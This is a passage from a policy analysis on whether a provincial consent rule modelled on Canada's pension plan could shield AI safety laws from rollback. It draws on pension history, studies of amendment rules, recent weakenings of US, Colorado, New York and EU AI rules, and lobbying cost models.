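The next attempt began with the financial crisis of 2008, which reduced private retirement savings and drew attention to the falling number of workplace pensions. Unions and the New Democratic Party again called for larger benefits under the plan. The higher contributions agreed in 1997 had stabilized the plan's finances, so expansion looked affordable.

In June 2010 the federal Conservative government and most provinces supported considering a modest increase. That December the federal finance minister dropped the idea and proposed voluntary workplace savings plans instead. Small businesses, an important group of Conservative supporters, opposed higher payroll contributions. Alberta also opposed expansion but could not have blocked it alone.

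After decades of using its veto to keep the Canada Pension Plan small, Ontario began pressing for a larger one by threatening to act alone. Its Liberal government announced a compulsory provincial pension in 2014 and passed the law for it in 2015. The plan would cover workers without a comparable workplace pension and was due to start in 2017 if Ottawa did nothing.

The federal Liberals and the New Democrats both promised to expand the Canada Pension Plan in the 2015 election, which the Liberals won in October. On 20 June 2016 the federal government and most of the provinces reached an agreement in principle, and the remaining participating provinces soon joined. Parliament passed the law that December, and Ontario abandoned its own pension plan. Contributions began to rise in January 2019. Quebec at first hesitated to copy the expansion because its population was older, but it later adopted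 a matching one.

The first higher contribution came eleven years after the financial crisis, but the consent rule caused little of that delay. For about five years the main obstacle was the federal government, which could have refused just as easily without the rule. Once Ottawa wanted an expansion, the governments agreed on one in only eight months. The wait from 2016 to 2019 was mostly to give employers and workers notice.

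Ontario's role may have a parallel in AI law. A state that can pass its own AI safety law has some leverage over a national government that is slow to update a shared one, because companies would rather follow one set of rules than two. Federal preemption would remove that leverage and leave the states only their votes under the consent rule, which they could use to stop a change but not to start one.

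### Hard amendment rules elsewhere

A few attempts to reform one pension plan cannot show how consent rules work in general. Researchers have studied many more cases by counting constitutional amendments, which usually need a supermajority, a referendum or the agreement of several bodies.

In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994), Donald Lutz compared the constitutions of the American states and about thirty countries. He scored the difficulty of each amendment procedure by adding up points for its steps, then compared the scores with the number of amendments per year. Constitutions with harder procedures were amended less often. Longer constitutions were amended more often, presumably because they contain more detail that can go out of date. An AI law with many technical definitions would have the same problem.

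Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), questioned whether the formal procedure mainly determines how often a constitution is amended. They found that published measures of the procedure's difficulty agreed poorly with one another. Countries that had often amended their previous constitution tended to amend the current one often too, and this history predicted amendments better than the difficulty of the procedure did. They call this habit amendment culture.

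Australia and Switzerland, whose rules resemble a double threshold, illustrate the point. In each country an amendment needs a majority of voters nationally and majorities in more than half of the states or cantons. Lutz scored the two procedures as almost equally difficult, yet the Swiss amended their constitution about eight times as often. Australians have approved only 8 of 45 proposals since 1901. Of the 37 that failed, 32 lost the national vote, so the requirement for majorities in most states was decisive in only five. That requirement may also have discouraged governments from proposing amendments, an effect that would not appear in the referendum results.

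In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2022), George Tsebelis argues that formal rules matter. He measures how hard it is for all the bodies with a veto to agree, and finds that amendments are rarer in countries where agreement is harder. He attributes the weak relationship found in earlier studies to the wide variation among countries with easy procedures, which obscures the pattern in a simple comparison. A strict procedure keeps amendments infrequent, but a country with an easy one may also amend rarely because nobody wants a change.

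These findings can be reconciled. Tsebelis is probably right that a sufficiently strict rule prevents many changes, but Ginsburg and Melton give good reason to doubt that anyone can predict how strict a particular rule will be from its wording alone. This is a problem for a consent rule in AI law because the governments would have no established habit of using it, whereas Canadian finance ministers have been reviewing the pension plan together for decades and know roughly what the others will accept.

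American tax law offers evidence about ordinary legislation. More than a dozen states require a supermajority of the legislature to raise some or all taxes. Simply comparing these states with the others can mislead, because voters may be more likely to adopt such a rule where legislators are inclined to raise taxes. Brian Knight, in *Supermajority Voting Requirements for Tax Increases* (2000), tried to correct for this by following the same states over time and accounting for how easily each could amend its constitution to adopt the rule. He found that the requirement lowered taxes. This supports the idea that requiring more votes for a change makes it less common, though in each case the votes were all within one legislature.

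Legislators also looked for ways around the requirement. California has required a two-thirds vote for state tax increases since 1978. In 1991 its legislature voted by simple majority to charge companies that had contributed to lead pollution, and called the charge a fee. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that it was a valid regulatory fee and did not need a two-thirds vote. In 2010 voters extended the two-thirds requirement to many such charges.

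## How AI safety rules have been weakened since 2025

Since January 2025, a US president has revoked an executive order on AI, Colorado has replaced its AI law before it took effect, New York has softened a safety act to get the governor's signature, and the European Union has postponed some of its AI rules by more than a year. Congress has tried to override state AI laws but has not yet done so. Those who had to agree ranged from one president to 27 national governments, so the cases give some idea of where a consent rule might have helped.

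Colorado's law and the postponed part of the EU's mostly concern the use of AI in decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Neither is AI safety law in the narrow sense used here, but both show what happens to AI rules when businesses object.

### The executive order of 2023

President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required developers to tell the federal government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Republicans had promised this in their 2024 platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation.

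The decision took one signature, and a consent rule could not have prevented it, because a president can revoke an executive order at any time. Such a rule could have protected the reporting duty only if Congress had first put it into a statute. CSIS notes that the revoked order still inspired the high compute thresholds in later state bills.

Federal policy has since moved partly back toward stricter oversight. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model can find software vulnerabilities, and the White House then considered requiring a safety review before companies release such models. The order it issued in June made the review voluntary. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* points out that the same administration used export controls to make Anthropic block foreign users from Mythos. When a president acts without a statute,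 the rules can tighten as quickly as they loosen, and companies and the public have little idea which to expect.

### Congress and the state laws

In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, but a budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. The White House and many technology companies supported the ban, arguing that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected.

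Senators tried to save the ban by narrowing it. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) examined the version released on 29 June, which cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, including those on child sexual abuse material and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. The drafters apparently wrote these exemptions for Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects recording artists from AI imitation. But to be exempt, a law also could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Tennessee's law applies almost entirely to AI companies, so Arnold and Bullock concluded that it would probably lose its exemption. Blackburn withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

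The states had no vote on the ban, but they helped defeat it in about seven weeks. Lobbying by other governments is still not a dependable substitute for a veto. Canada's provinces were just as angry about the cuts to health and welfare transfers and failed to stop them. The ban was also unusually easy to oppose because it threatened popular child safety laws as well as less familiar laws on frontier models.

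The administration then tried other routes. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a light federal law that would displace existing and future state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but a state may repeal its own law in response to a lawsuit or the loss of a grant.

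In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft AI bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also preempt state law by barring states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

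Senate negotiators were working on a stricter draft by September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress has passed neither draft.

A consent rule that covered only rollbacks would be hard to apply to these bills. The Senate draft would remove California's and New York's laws but add a power that neither state has. Someone would have to decide whether the exchange left the public better protected, and the companies, the states and the safety groups would probably disagree. The pension rule avoids this problem by covering changes in either direction.

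### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive state AI law in the country. The Act covered businesses that used "high-risk" AI in decisions about jobs, housing, health care, insurance, education and financial services. They had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year, tell consumers about the system and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

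Businesses disliked the law from the start, and Governor Jared Polis had reservations. The legislature failed to agree on a rewrite in its regular 2025 session and again in a special session that August. It then postponed the law's starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 to allow time for another attempt.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the law on 9 April 2026, and the federal Justice Department intervened in the case. The litigation led to a suspension of enforcement. Five weeks after xAI sued, on 14 May, Colorado repealed the act and replaced it with one that starts on 1 January 2027. The original law therefore never applied to anyone. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but legislators had been trying to rewrite the act for a year before it.

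The new law is a rollback in the sense used here, because fewer duties apply and they start 11 months later than the legislature first promised. Part of the change may well have been an improvement, and not everyone regards the law as a retreat. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as shifting attention from the technology to its effects on people. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls it narrower than the old law but still significant for the systems it covers.

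Business groups have kept pressing for changes since the new law passed. Colorado's attorney general is writing detailed rules under the law and held a hearing on them on 26 October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that month that enforcement was still suspended. Technology companies, banks and other industries asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

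In a letter, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties or, failing that, a grace period or staged dates. The final rules would appear only shortly before the starting date, and the state had published no estimate of their cost. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied that such a promise binds no one and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around.

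The complaint about timing is reasonable, since a company can hardly build a system of human review before it knows what the state will accept as review. But granting the request would delay the law for a third time, and the attorney general could in effect impose the same delay by choosing not to enforce the law. A consent rule that covered only acts of the legislature would not apply to that choice. Canada's pension law addresses a similar problem by requiring provincial consent for changes to contribution rates made by regulation.

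### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Technology companies lobbied for a veto or changes for six months before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. She signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it in its next session, as New York governors often do.

The bill New York's legislature passed would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version later agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped this ban and followed California's law more closely, so developers mainly have to publish and follow their own safety frameworks. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Hochul and the companies wanted the two states' rules to match, which would reduce the cost of complying with both.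 Critics thought the companies got most of what they had asked for.

Parts of the act are still stricter than California's law. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with the usual 15 days in California. AI Law Tracker lists 1 January 2027 as the starting date.

A consent rule would have made little difference. If the original bill had required other governments to agree to any amendment, Governor Hochul could not have counted on the changes and would probably have vetoed it. Legislators who want a consent rule may have to accept weaker duties, because a governor will be more cautious about signing a law that is hard to amend.

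CSIS finds this pattern in other states, where the strictest bills have failed and milder ones that resemble what companies already do have become law. At least one state is an exception. In 2026, Illinois approved a law that requires outside evaluation of frontier models, a requirement that New York and California had both dropped.

### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI reported spending about $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, almost seven times as much. Both amounts are small compared with the lobbying budgets of the largest technology companies. The disclosures cover lobbying on every subject, so they do not show how much went towards weakening safety rules.

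The sums committed to elections are much larger. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that can raise unlimited amounts, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single national policy instead of separate state laws. That November it chose its first target, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress.

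Companies and donors have also funded candidates who favour AI safeguards. Public First, led by two former members of Congress, one from each party, set up a rival network to support them. In February 2026 Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of that network. The industry is therefore divided in its lobbying, though on these early figures the opponents of state regulation had several times as much money.

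It is hard to tell how much any of this changed. The 99 to 1 vote against the ban on state laws came a month before Leading the Future existed, and Colorado legislators' doubts about their law had little to do with election spending. The campaign against Bores may have had more effect by discouraging legislators elsewhere from sponsoring similar bills, but nobody can count how many bills they decided against.

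### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The EU is the hardest test for the idea of a consent rule because its ordinary lawmaking already includes a double threshold. National governments vote in the Council of the EU, where a law needs the support of at least 55 per cent of member states (15 of the 27). Those states must also have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, according to the treaty wording given in Lewik's *Qualified majority for acting in the Council of the European Union*. Most laws also need a majority in the directly elected European Parliament.

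The EU Council's usual threshold is slightly easier to meet than the Canadian pension rule, which requires two thirds of provinces with two thirds of the population. Any thirteen EU states can block a law. A smaller group can also block one if it includes at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the population. Germany, France and Italy therefore cannot block a law by themselves, even though they have nearly half the EU's people, whereas Ontario alone can block a pension change. For proposals that come from neither the European Commission (the EU's executive) nor the EU's foreign policy chief, the threshold rises to 72 per cent of states, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*.

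#### What changed

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, and the Council adopted the final text on 29 June. The process took just over seven months, which is quick for an EU law.

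The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI built into regulated products moved back a year, to August 2028. The omnibus also removes overlapping safety rules for machinery. Providers of systems that generate text and images got four more months to label their output. Şeker (2026), in *AB, yüksek riskli yapay zeka kurallarını erteledi*, also reported a new deadline of August 2027 for governments to set up the supervised test environments that the act requires.

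The omnibus made the law stricter in one respect by banning, from December 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban is a response to a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok. The new dates do not apply to the duties on the most capable general-purpose models, which began in August 2025 and are the part of the act closest to AI safety law. Just Security says those duties are thin and that the EU is already cutting them back under competitive pressure.

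#### The reasons given

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. These standards tell companies in detail how to meet a general duty, for example how to test a system for accuracy. Without them, companies would have had to comply in August 2026 with no agreed way to show that they had. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, says the changes help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions.

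Critics attacked the omnibus for opposite reasons. The Greens and The Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the act, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Several groups on the right and the centrist Renew Europe thought it simplified too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, similarly argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels has only gained time. datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* also found that, apart from the delays, the omnibus gave less relief than expected.

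The technology industry is well represented in Brussels. In 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added up the spending that technology companies declare in the EU's lobbying register and put it at about €151 million a year, a third more than in 2023. The total covers all digital policy. Late standards would still have been a problem if nobody had lobbied.

#### The votes

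Member states' ambassadors approved the provisional agreement within a week, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). Parliament's two responsible committees then passed it by 93 to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

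HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* breaks down that vote by party. The three largest groups in favour were the centre-right, the centre-left and Renew Europe. The Greens had objections to the omnibus but welcomed the ban on sexual images, and they voted in favour by 35 to 2, with 9 abstentions. Only The Left was mainly opposed. Of the 174 abstentions, 135 came from three right-wing groups that wanted the law weakened further.

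The votes in favour fell 13 short of two thirds of the members who took part. A two-thirds rule that counted abstentions would have stopped the omnibus, but mostly because of members who thought it did not go far enough. They could have used their power to block it to demand a longer delay.

The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2026) record no votes against the omnibus and no abstentions. They list the states that opposed or abstained on other laws that day, such as one on farmers' contracts, so every government appears to have supported the omnibus. Even a rule requiring unanimity would not have blocked it.

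Two governments explained their doubts in writing. Greece expressed "strong dissatisfaction" with the delay in labelling AI-generated content. It considered labelling important for democracy and had asked for no extension. Belgium also regretted the delay but supported the package, saying that its agreement was "contingent" on the ban on sexual images. Neither country could have blocked the omnibus alone, but they might have looked for allies if the labelling delay had come up for a separate vote. A consent rule for AI law would be stronger if governments had to consent to each weakening change separately, so that they could not bundle it with something popular.

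#### Why the double threshold did not help

A double threshold protects a law only if enough governments want to keep it unchanged, and by 2026 all EU governments preferred to delay the high-risk rules. They shared a worry about Europe's competitiveness, were missing the same standards and faced the same August deadline. Canada's provinces often disagree over pensions because their age structures, finances and governing parties differ. EU governments also differ in many ways, but few seem to have thought they would gain from enforcing the high-risk rules on time.

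The Council's threshold also applies to every ordinary EU law, including the AI Act in 2024, so it makes the act no harder to change than it was to pass. The governments that had just agreed on the act could agree on the omnibus by the same procedure, without having to persuade any outside group. The pension rule differs because it requires the provinces' consent in addition to Parliament's vote.

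The need for broad agreement may have limited the changes. The final text gave providers less extra time for labelling than the Commission had proposed. But Parliament also negotiated the text, and the votes do not show which institution secured the shorter extension.

The vote in Parliament suggests that a government's consent can also hide considerable disagreement among its country's elected representatives. The French government recorded no objection to the omnibus in the Council, but only 7 of the 73 French members who voted in Parliament supported it, while 57 abstained and 9 opposed it. Those who didn't support it had very different reasons.

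The next changes may not need a Council majority. The omnibus requires the Commission to decide by 2 August 2027 whether it can limit some of the duties on AI in products where other EU safety laws already give equal protection. Any limits will be set through delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Council needs a qualified majority to object, so the double threshold that normally protects existing law would here protect the change. The Commission complained that the deadline could turn a continuing task into a one-off exercise.

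### Canada's missing AI law

Canada has no binding AI safety statute that a consent rule could protect. The federal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. A House of Commons committee was still studying the bill on 6 January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session and the bill lapsed.

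The government published a new strategy, "AI for All", in June 2026. It combines public investment, safety institutions, voluntary codes and some targeted legislation, which Just Security describes as planned but uncertain. The strategy names no oversight authority and sets up no means of enforcement against private companies. Canada does have binding rules for the federal government's own use of AI. Officials must assess the impact of an automated system before it makes decisions about people, and those people must be told and be able to challenge the result. But the Treasury Board sets these rules by directive and can change them without a vote in Parliament.

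A Canadian consent rule for AI would have to come with a new law. As in the 1960s, Ottawa would then have to decide whether it needs the provinces enough to give them a veto.

### The cases compared

The table's last column assumes that each law had contained a rule like the pension plan's, covering delays and narrower duties as well as repeal.

| Case | Route | Time taken | Would a consent rule have applied? |
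|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | Revocation by the next president | First day in office | No, because it was not a statute |
| Ban on state AI laws | Budget bill in Congress | Failed after about seven weeks | Only if federal law had given the states a vote on preemption |
| US order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Lawsuits and funding conditions | One signature; the pressure continues | No, unless a state responded by weakening its own law |
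| Colorado's AI Act | Delay, then repeal and replacement | Two years from passage to replacement | Yes, but not to the suspension of enforcement |
| New York's RAISE Act | Amendments agreed with the governor before signature | Six months | In form, yes; in practice the governor could have vetoed the bill |
| EU AI Act | Amending law passed by Parliament and Council | Just over seven months | A double threshold did apply, and no government voted against |
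| Canada's AI and Data Act | Bill lapsed at the end of the session | Two and a half years after introduction | No, because it never became law |

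## How a consent rule changes the cost of lobbying

A rule like the pension plan's would make it more expensive for companies to weaken an AI law but cheaper for them to block changes, including ones that would make it stricter. Economists and political scientists have studied both effects in legislatures, and much of their reasoning also applies to a group of governments.

### The costs of being outvoted and of reaching agreement

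In 1962 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members of a group a sensible person would require to agree before the group could act. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* weighs the harm that a person expects from being outvoted against the time and effort of reaching agreement. As more members have to agree, the expected harm falls, and it disappears under unanimity because anyone can refuse, but reaching agreement takes more time and effort. The best rule is the one that minimizes the total of the two.

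Suppose someone rates the harm from being outvoted at 60 if four of ten governments must agree, 25 if seven must, and zero if all ten must. They rate the burden of reaching agreement at 10, 20 and 90 under the same three rules. The totals are 70, 45 and 90, so they would choose the rule requiring seven.

Bargaining gets harder most quickly as a consent rule approaches unanimity. Under a less demanding rule, if one government asks for too much, the others can usually turn to another. Under unanimity, every government's consent is required, so each gains by holding out. Ontario is always in this position under the pension rule, because no change can pass without it.

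Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about a simple majority. They expect people to want a stricter rule for decisions that could do them serious harm, such as taking away established property rights, and a looser one for most other public business. A supporter of AI safety law could use this argument to defend a consent rule for rollbacks, since a catastrophe would be much worse than a slow negotiation. An AI company could use the same argument to demand a veto over new duties.

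The theory also assumes that people choose the rule before they know which side they will be on in later votes. Large AI developers already know they will be regulated, so they would probably judge a consent rule by whether they liked the law it protected.

### When an extra veto makes a difference

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary for a change. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, argues that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their views move further apart and as the members of each become more united. For example, after EU governments gave up unanimity for many economic laws in 1987, the EU passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

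Giving another party a veto makes no difference if it would accept every change that the existing veto holders accept. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, gives the example of a party whose views lie between those of two others that already have vetoes. Suppose an AI law requires ten safety tests. Alberta would prefer four, British Columbia six and Quebec eight, and each will accept any number that is no further from its preference than ten is. Quebec will then accept no fewer than six tests, and the other two provinces will accept anything that Quebec does, so their vetoes add nothing to Quebec's. Ten provinces with Quebec's preference would also protect the law no better than Quebec alone.

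Whoever writes the proposal also has an advantage, because provinces cannot amend a pension bill after Parliament has passed it. Under the same rule for AI, Ottawa could propose six tests even if it wanted only two, and Quebec would have to accept or reject all six. An AI company would therefore have good reason to concentrate its lobbying on Ottawa and seek a bill just mild enough for the provinces to accept.

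A government that refuses everything makes the threshold harder for the others to meet. In Tsebelis's example, four of six parties must agree but one always votes no, so four of the remaining five must agree. If three provinces would never consent to a change in an AI law, all seven others would have to agree, and each would gain a veto.

Tsebelis doesn't say whether more vetoes are good or bad, since that depends on whether one likes the existing law.

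### The price of weakening and the price of blocking

Suppose a company could win over each province for a certain price, whether it wants the province to consent to a rollback or to refuse an update. The prices in this table are invented, but the groups of provinces have to meet the real Canada Pension Plan thresholds.

| Province | Price ($ million) | Cheapest group that can weaken the law | Cheapest group that can stop an update |
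|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 30 | 30 | |
| Quebec | 20 | | |
| British Columbia | 12 | 12 | |
| Alberta | 10 | 10 | |
| Manitoba | 5 | | |
| Saskatchewan | 5 | | |
| Nova Scotia | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| New Brunswick | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Prince Edward Island | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **95** | **65** | **13** |

To weaken the law, the company needs the consent of seven provinces, including Ontario. The cheapest seven that pass the population test are all the provinces except Quebec, Manitoba and Saskatchewan, and winning them over would cost $65 million. Leaving out Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta instead would save the most money, but the remaining seven would fail the test. To stop an update, the company needs to win over only the four Atlantic provinces, which would cost $13 million.

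The company also has to lobby the federal government. Suppose that costs $40 million, whether it wants a rollback passed or an update stopped.

| What the company wants | Ordinary law | Pension rule | Pension rule if Ontario's price falls to $8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| To weaken the law | $40 million | $105 million | $83 million |
| To stop an update | $40 million | $13 million | $8 million |

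In this example, the pension rule makes a rollback more than twice as expensive and cuts the cost of stopping an update by two thirds. If Ontario hoped for a large AI investment, it might become the cheapest blocking group on its own, as the last column shows.

Different prices would change the totals, but if lobbying a province to refuse costs the same as lobbying it to consent, blocking a change can never cost more than getting it approved. This is because every group of provinces that can approve a change includes Ontario, which can block it alone. In practice, the two prices may differ. A province that badly wanted a stricter law might be expensive to turn against an update and impossible to persuade to support a rollback.

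### When the other side can also spend

Supporters of an AI law could make counter-offers to try to keep the same provinces from consenting to a rollback. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models this kind of contest, in which one buyer makes offers for votes and an opponent sees the offers and may respond. The first buyer often does best by paying for more than a bare majority of votes.

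Suppose a buyer wants to win the vote of a three-member committee that decides by majority. The members care only about money, and an opponent has $1 million to spend. If the buyer pays only two members, the opponent can get the third for almost nothing and then needs only one of the other two. The buyer therefore has to pay those two $1 million each, or $2 million in all. Paying all three members $500,000 each costs only $1.5 million and works just as well, since the opponent would have to outbid the buyer for two of them.

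The buyer therefore needs one and a half times the opponent's budget. This ratio is called the hurdle factor and comes from *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures* (Myerson and Diermeier, 1999). *Sequential legislative lobbying* (Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets, 2012) calculates it for several real voting rules. The same method gives a hurdle factor of 3.75 for the pension rule.

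| Rule | Hurdle factor for passing a change |
|---|---|
| Majority in a committee of three | 1.5 |
| Canada's general constitutional method, 1981 census | 3 |
| Canada Pension Plan rule | 3.75 |
| Victoria scheme, a 1971 proposal for amending Canada's constitution | 5 |
| United Nations Security Council | 6.43 |

Suppose the defenders of an AI law have $10 million. Ontario can block alone, Quebec can block with British Columbia or Alberta, and any four provinces can block together, so the company must offer each of these groups at least $10 million. The cheapest way is to offer $10 million to Ontario, $7.5 million to Quebec and $2.5 million to each of the other eight provinces. The total is $37.5 million, or 3.75 times what the defenders have, and it is spread over all ten provinces even though seven would be enough.

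The company also has to win over the federal government. Treating it as a single decision-maker adds 1 to the factor, bringing it to 4.75, compared with 1 for an ordinary law. In early spending on AI in American elections, opponents of state regulation committed about five times as much as Anthropic gave to the other side. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that a united industry might be able to afford the lobbying needed under such a rule.

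Stopping a change is far cheaper than passing one. Under the Security Council's rule, Le Breton and colleagues found a factor of 1, because a buyer can concentrate on the permanent members, each of which has a veto. The factor is also 1 under the pension rule, since a company could match whatever an update's supporters could offer Ontario.

The buyer needs a smaller advantage in the version by Le Breton and colleagues where all the voters prefer the change and care about the result. If most provinces already thought an AI law too strict, a company might pay very little to have it weakened.

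Myerson and Diermeier also find that when other bodies have to agree, a legislative chamber may have reason to adopt stricter internal rules, because a chamber that is harder to win over can get more from the lobby. A province might likewise require a vote in its legislature before the cabinet could consent. That would make its consent more public but slow down every update.

### What a government's price consists of

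The price in these models can be the expense of helping a legislator rather than a bribe. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbyists mostly supply policy information, political intelligence and labour to carefully chosen legislators. An AI company might explain a technical amendment to a small province with no staff able to assess it. This help would cost the company little if the province already favoured the amendment, but a firmly opposed province might refuse any offer. The cost of a rollback therefore depends mainly on the provinces that neither favour it already nor firmly oppose it.

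The price of a province's consent can also fall when other provinces are willing to consent. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* explains that paying more members than necessary makes each less likely to cast the deciding vote, so they accept smaller payments. A small province might see no point in refusing a rollback that eight others supported. This reasoning would never apply to Ontario, because its refusal alone would always block the rollback.

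Requiring more governments to consent also does not guarantee closer scrutiny. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes how each holder of a veto may rely on the others to study a proposal, so a bad one occasionally passes without anyone reading it carefully. The result can be worse than if a single legislature had decided. This could happen in AI law if an amendment to the method for counting training operations looked routine but released several companies from their duties. A shared technical office that reported to all the provinces would reduce the risk, but companies that influenced the office would influence every province at once.

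Facchini and Testa (2016), in *Corruption and Bicameral Reforms*, studied proposals in American states to abolish one legislative chamber. They found that a second chamber may weaken lawmakers' bargaining power against a lobby when lawmakers face a hard deadline. The pension rule avoids this problem by setting no deadline for consent.

### The chance that enough provinces agree

The chance that a rollback would succeed is another measure of the protection. Suppose Parliament has passed one and each province has a 50 per cent chance of consenting, whatever the others do. At least seven provinces would consent only 17.2 per cent of the time. Ontario must be among them, which lowers the chance to 12.7 per cent. The rollback also fails if Quebec and either British Columbia or Alberta refuse, which lowers the chance slightly further.

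| Chance that each province consents | Seven or more consent | Seven or more, including Ontario | Both tests met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| 80% | 87.9% | 73.1% | 69.6% |

The rule therefore protects the law well when provinces are undecided, but poorly when most of them favour a rollback. If each province has a 50 per cent chance of consenting, the rule stops almost nine rollbacks in ten. At 80 per cent, it stops about three in ten. The same odds apply to updates, so a needed update would fail about three times in ten even if each province were 80 per cent likely to accept it.

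A company can also try again. If it made five independent attempts, each with an 11.2 per cent chance of success, it would have a 45 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the rule set no deadline for consent, the company might not need a new bill, since it could wait for an election in a province that had withheld consent.

A successful rollback would also be worth more, because the rule would then protect the weaker law. *Pressure Groups, Special Interests, and the Constitution*, another chapter by Buchanan and Tullock, argues that organized interests spend on politics according to the profit they expect from it, and suggests stricter agreement rules as a possible remedy. But a stricter rule could raise the expected profit if it made a rollback last long enough. Suppose a rollback would save an industry $50 million a year. Under ordinary law it has a 50 per cent chance of passing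 and would last four years, until a new government reversed it, so the expected gain is $100 million. Under the pension rule the chance falls to 11.2 per cent, but if the rollback then lasted 20 years, the expected gain would be $112 million, giving the industry slightly more reason to lobby.

### Pressure on every government at once

In the coin-toss calculation, the provinces decide independently. In practice, a recession or a threat to withhold investment might affect all of them. Suppose conditions are bad half the time and good the other half, and each province is 80 per cent likely to consent to a rollback in bad conditions but only 20 per cent likely in good ones. Each province still consents half the time on average, but the rollback now succeeds about 35 per cent of the time instead of 11. If the two figures are 90 and 10 per cent, it succeeds about 44 per cent of the time. If the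 provinces always decide alike, it succeeds 50 per cent of the time, the same as if only one of them had a vote.

AI companies can put pressure on a single province or on several at once. An offer to build a data centre appeals to a single province, since only one can have the building. It may make other provinces less cooperative if they had hoped for the data centre themselves. A company that wanted seven provinces to consent would have to make seven such offers or find other ways to persuade some of them.

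The argument that strict rules will drive AI investment abroad applies to the whole country. A developer could not avoid a national safety law by moving from Alberta to Nova Scotia, but it could threaten to expand in the United States instead. It could also threaten to withhold its newest model from Canada, which would affect users in every province. A company can repeat these arguments to each provincial government with little extra work.

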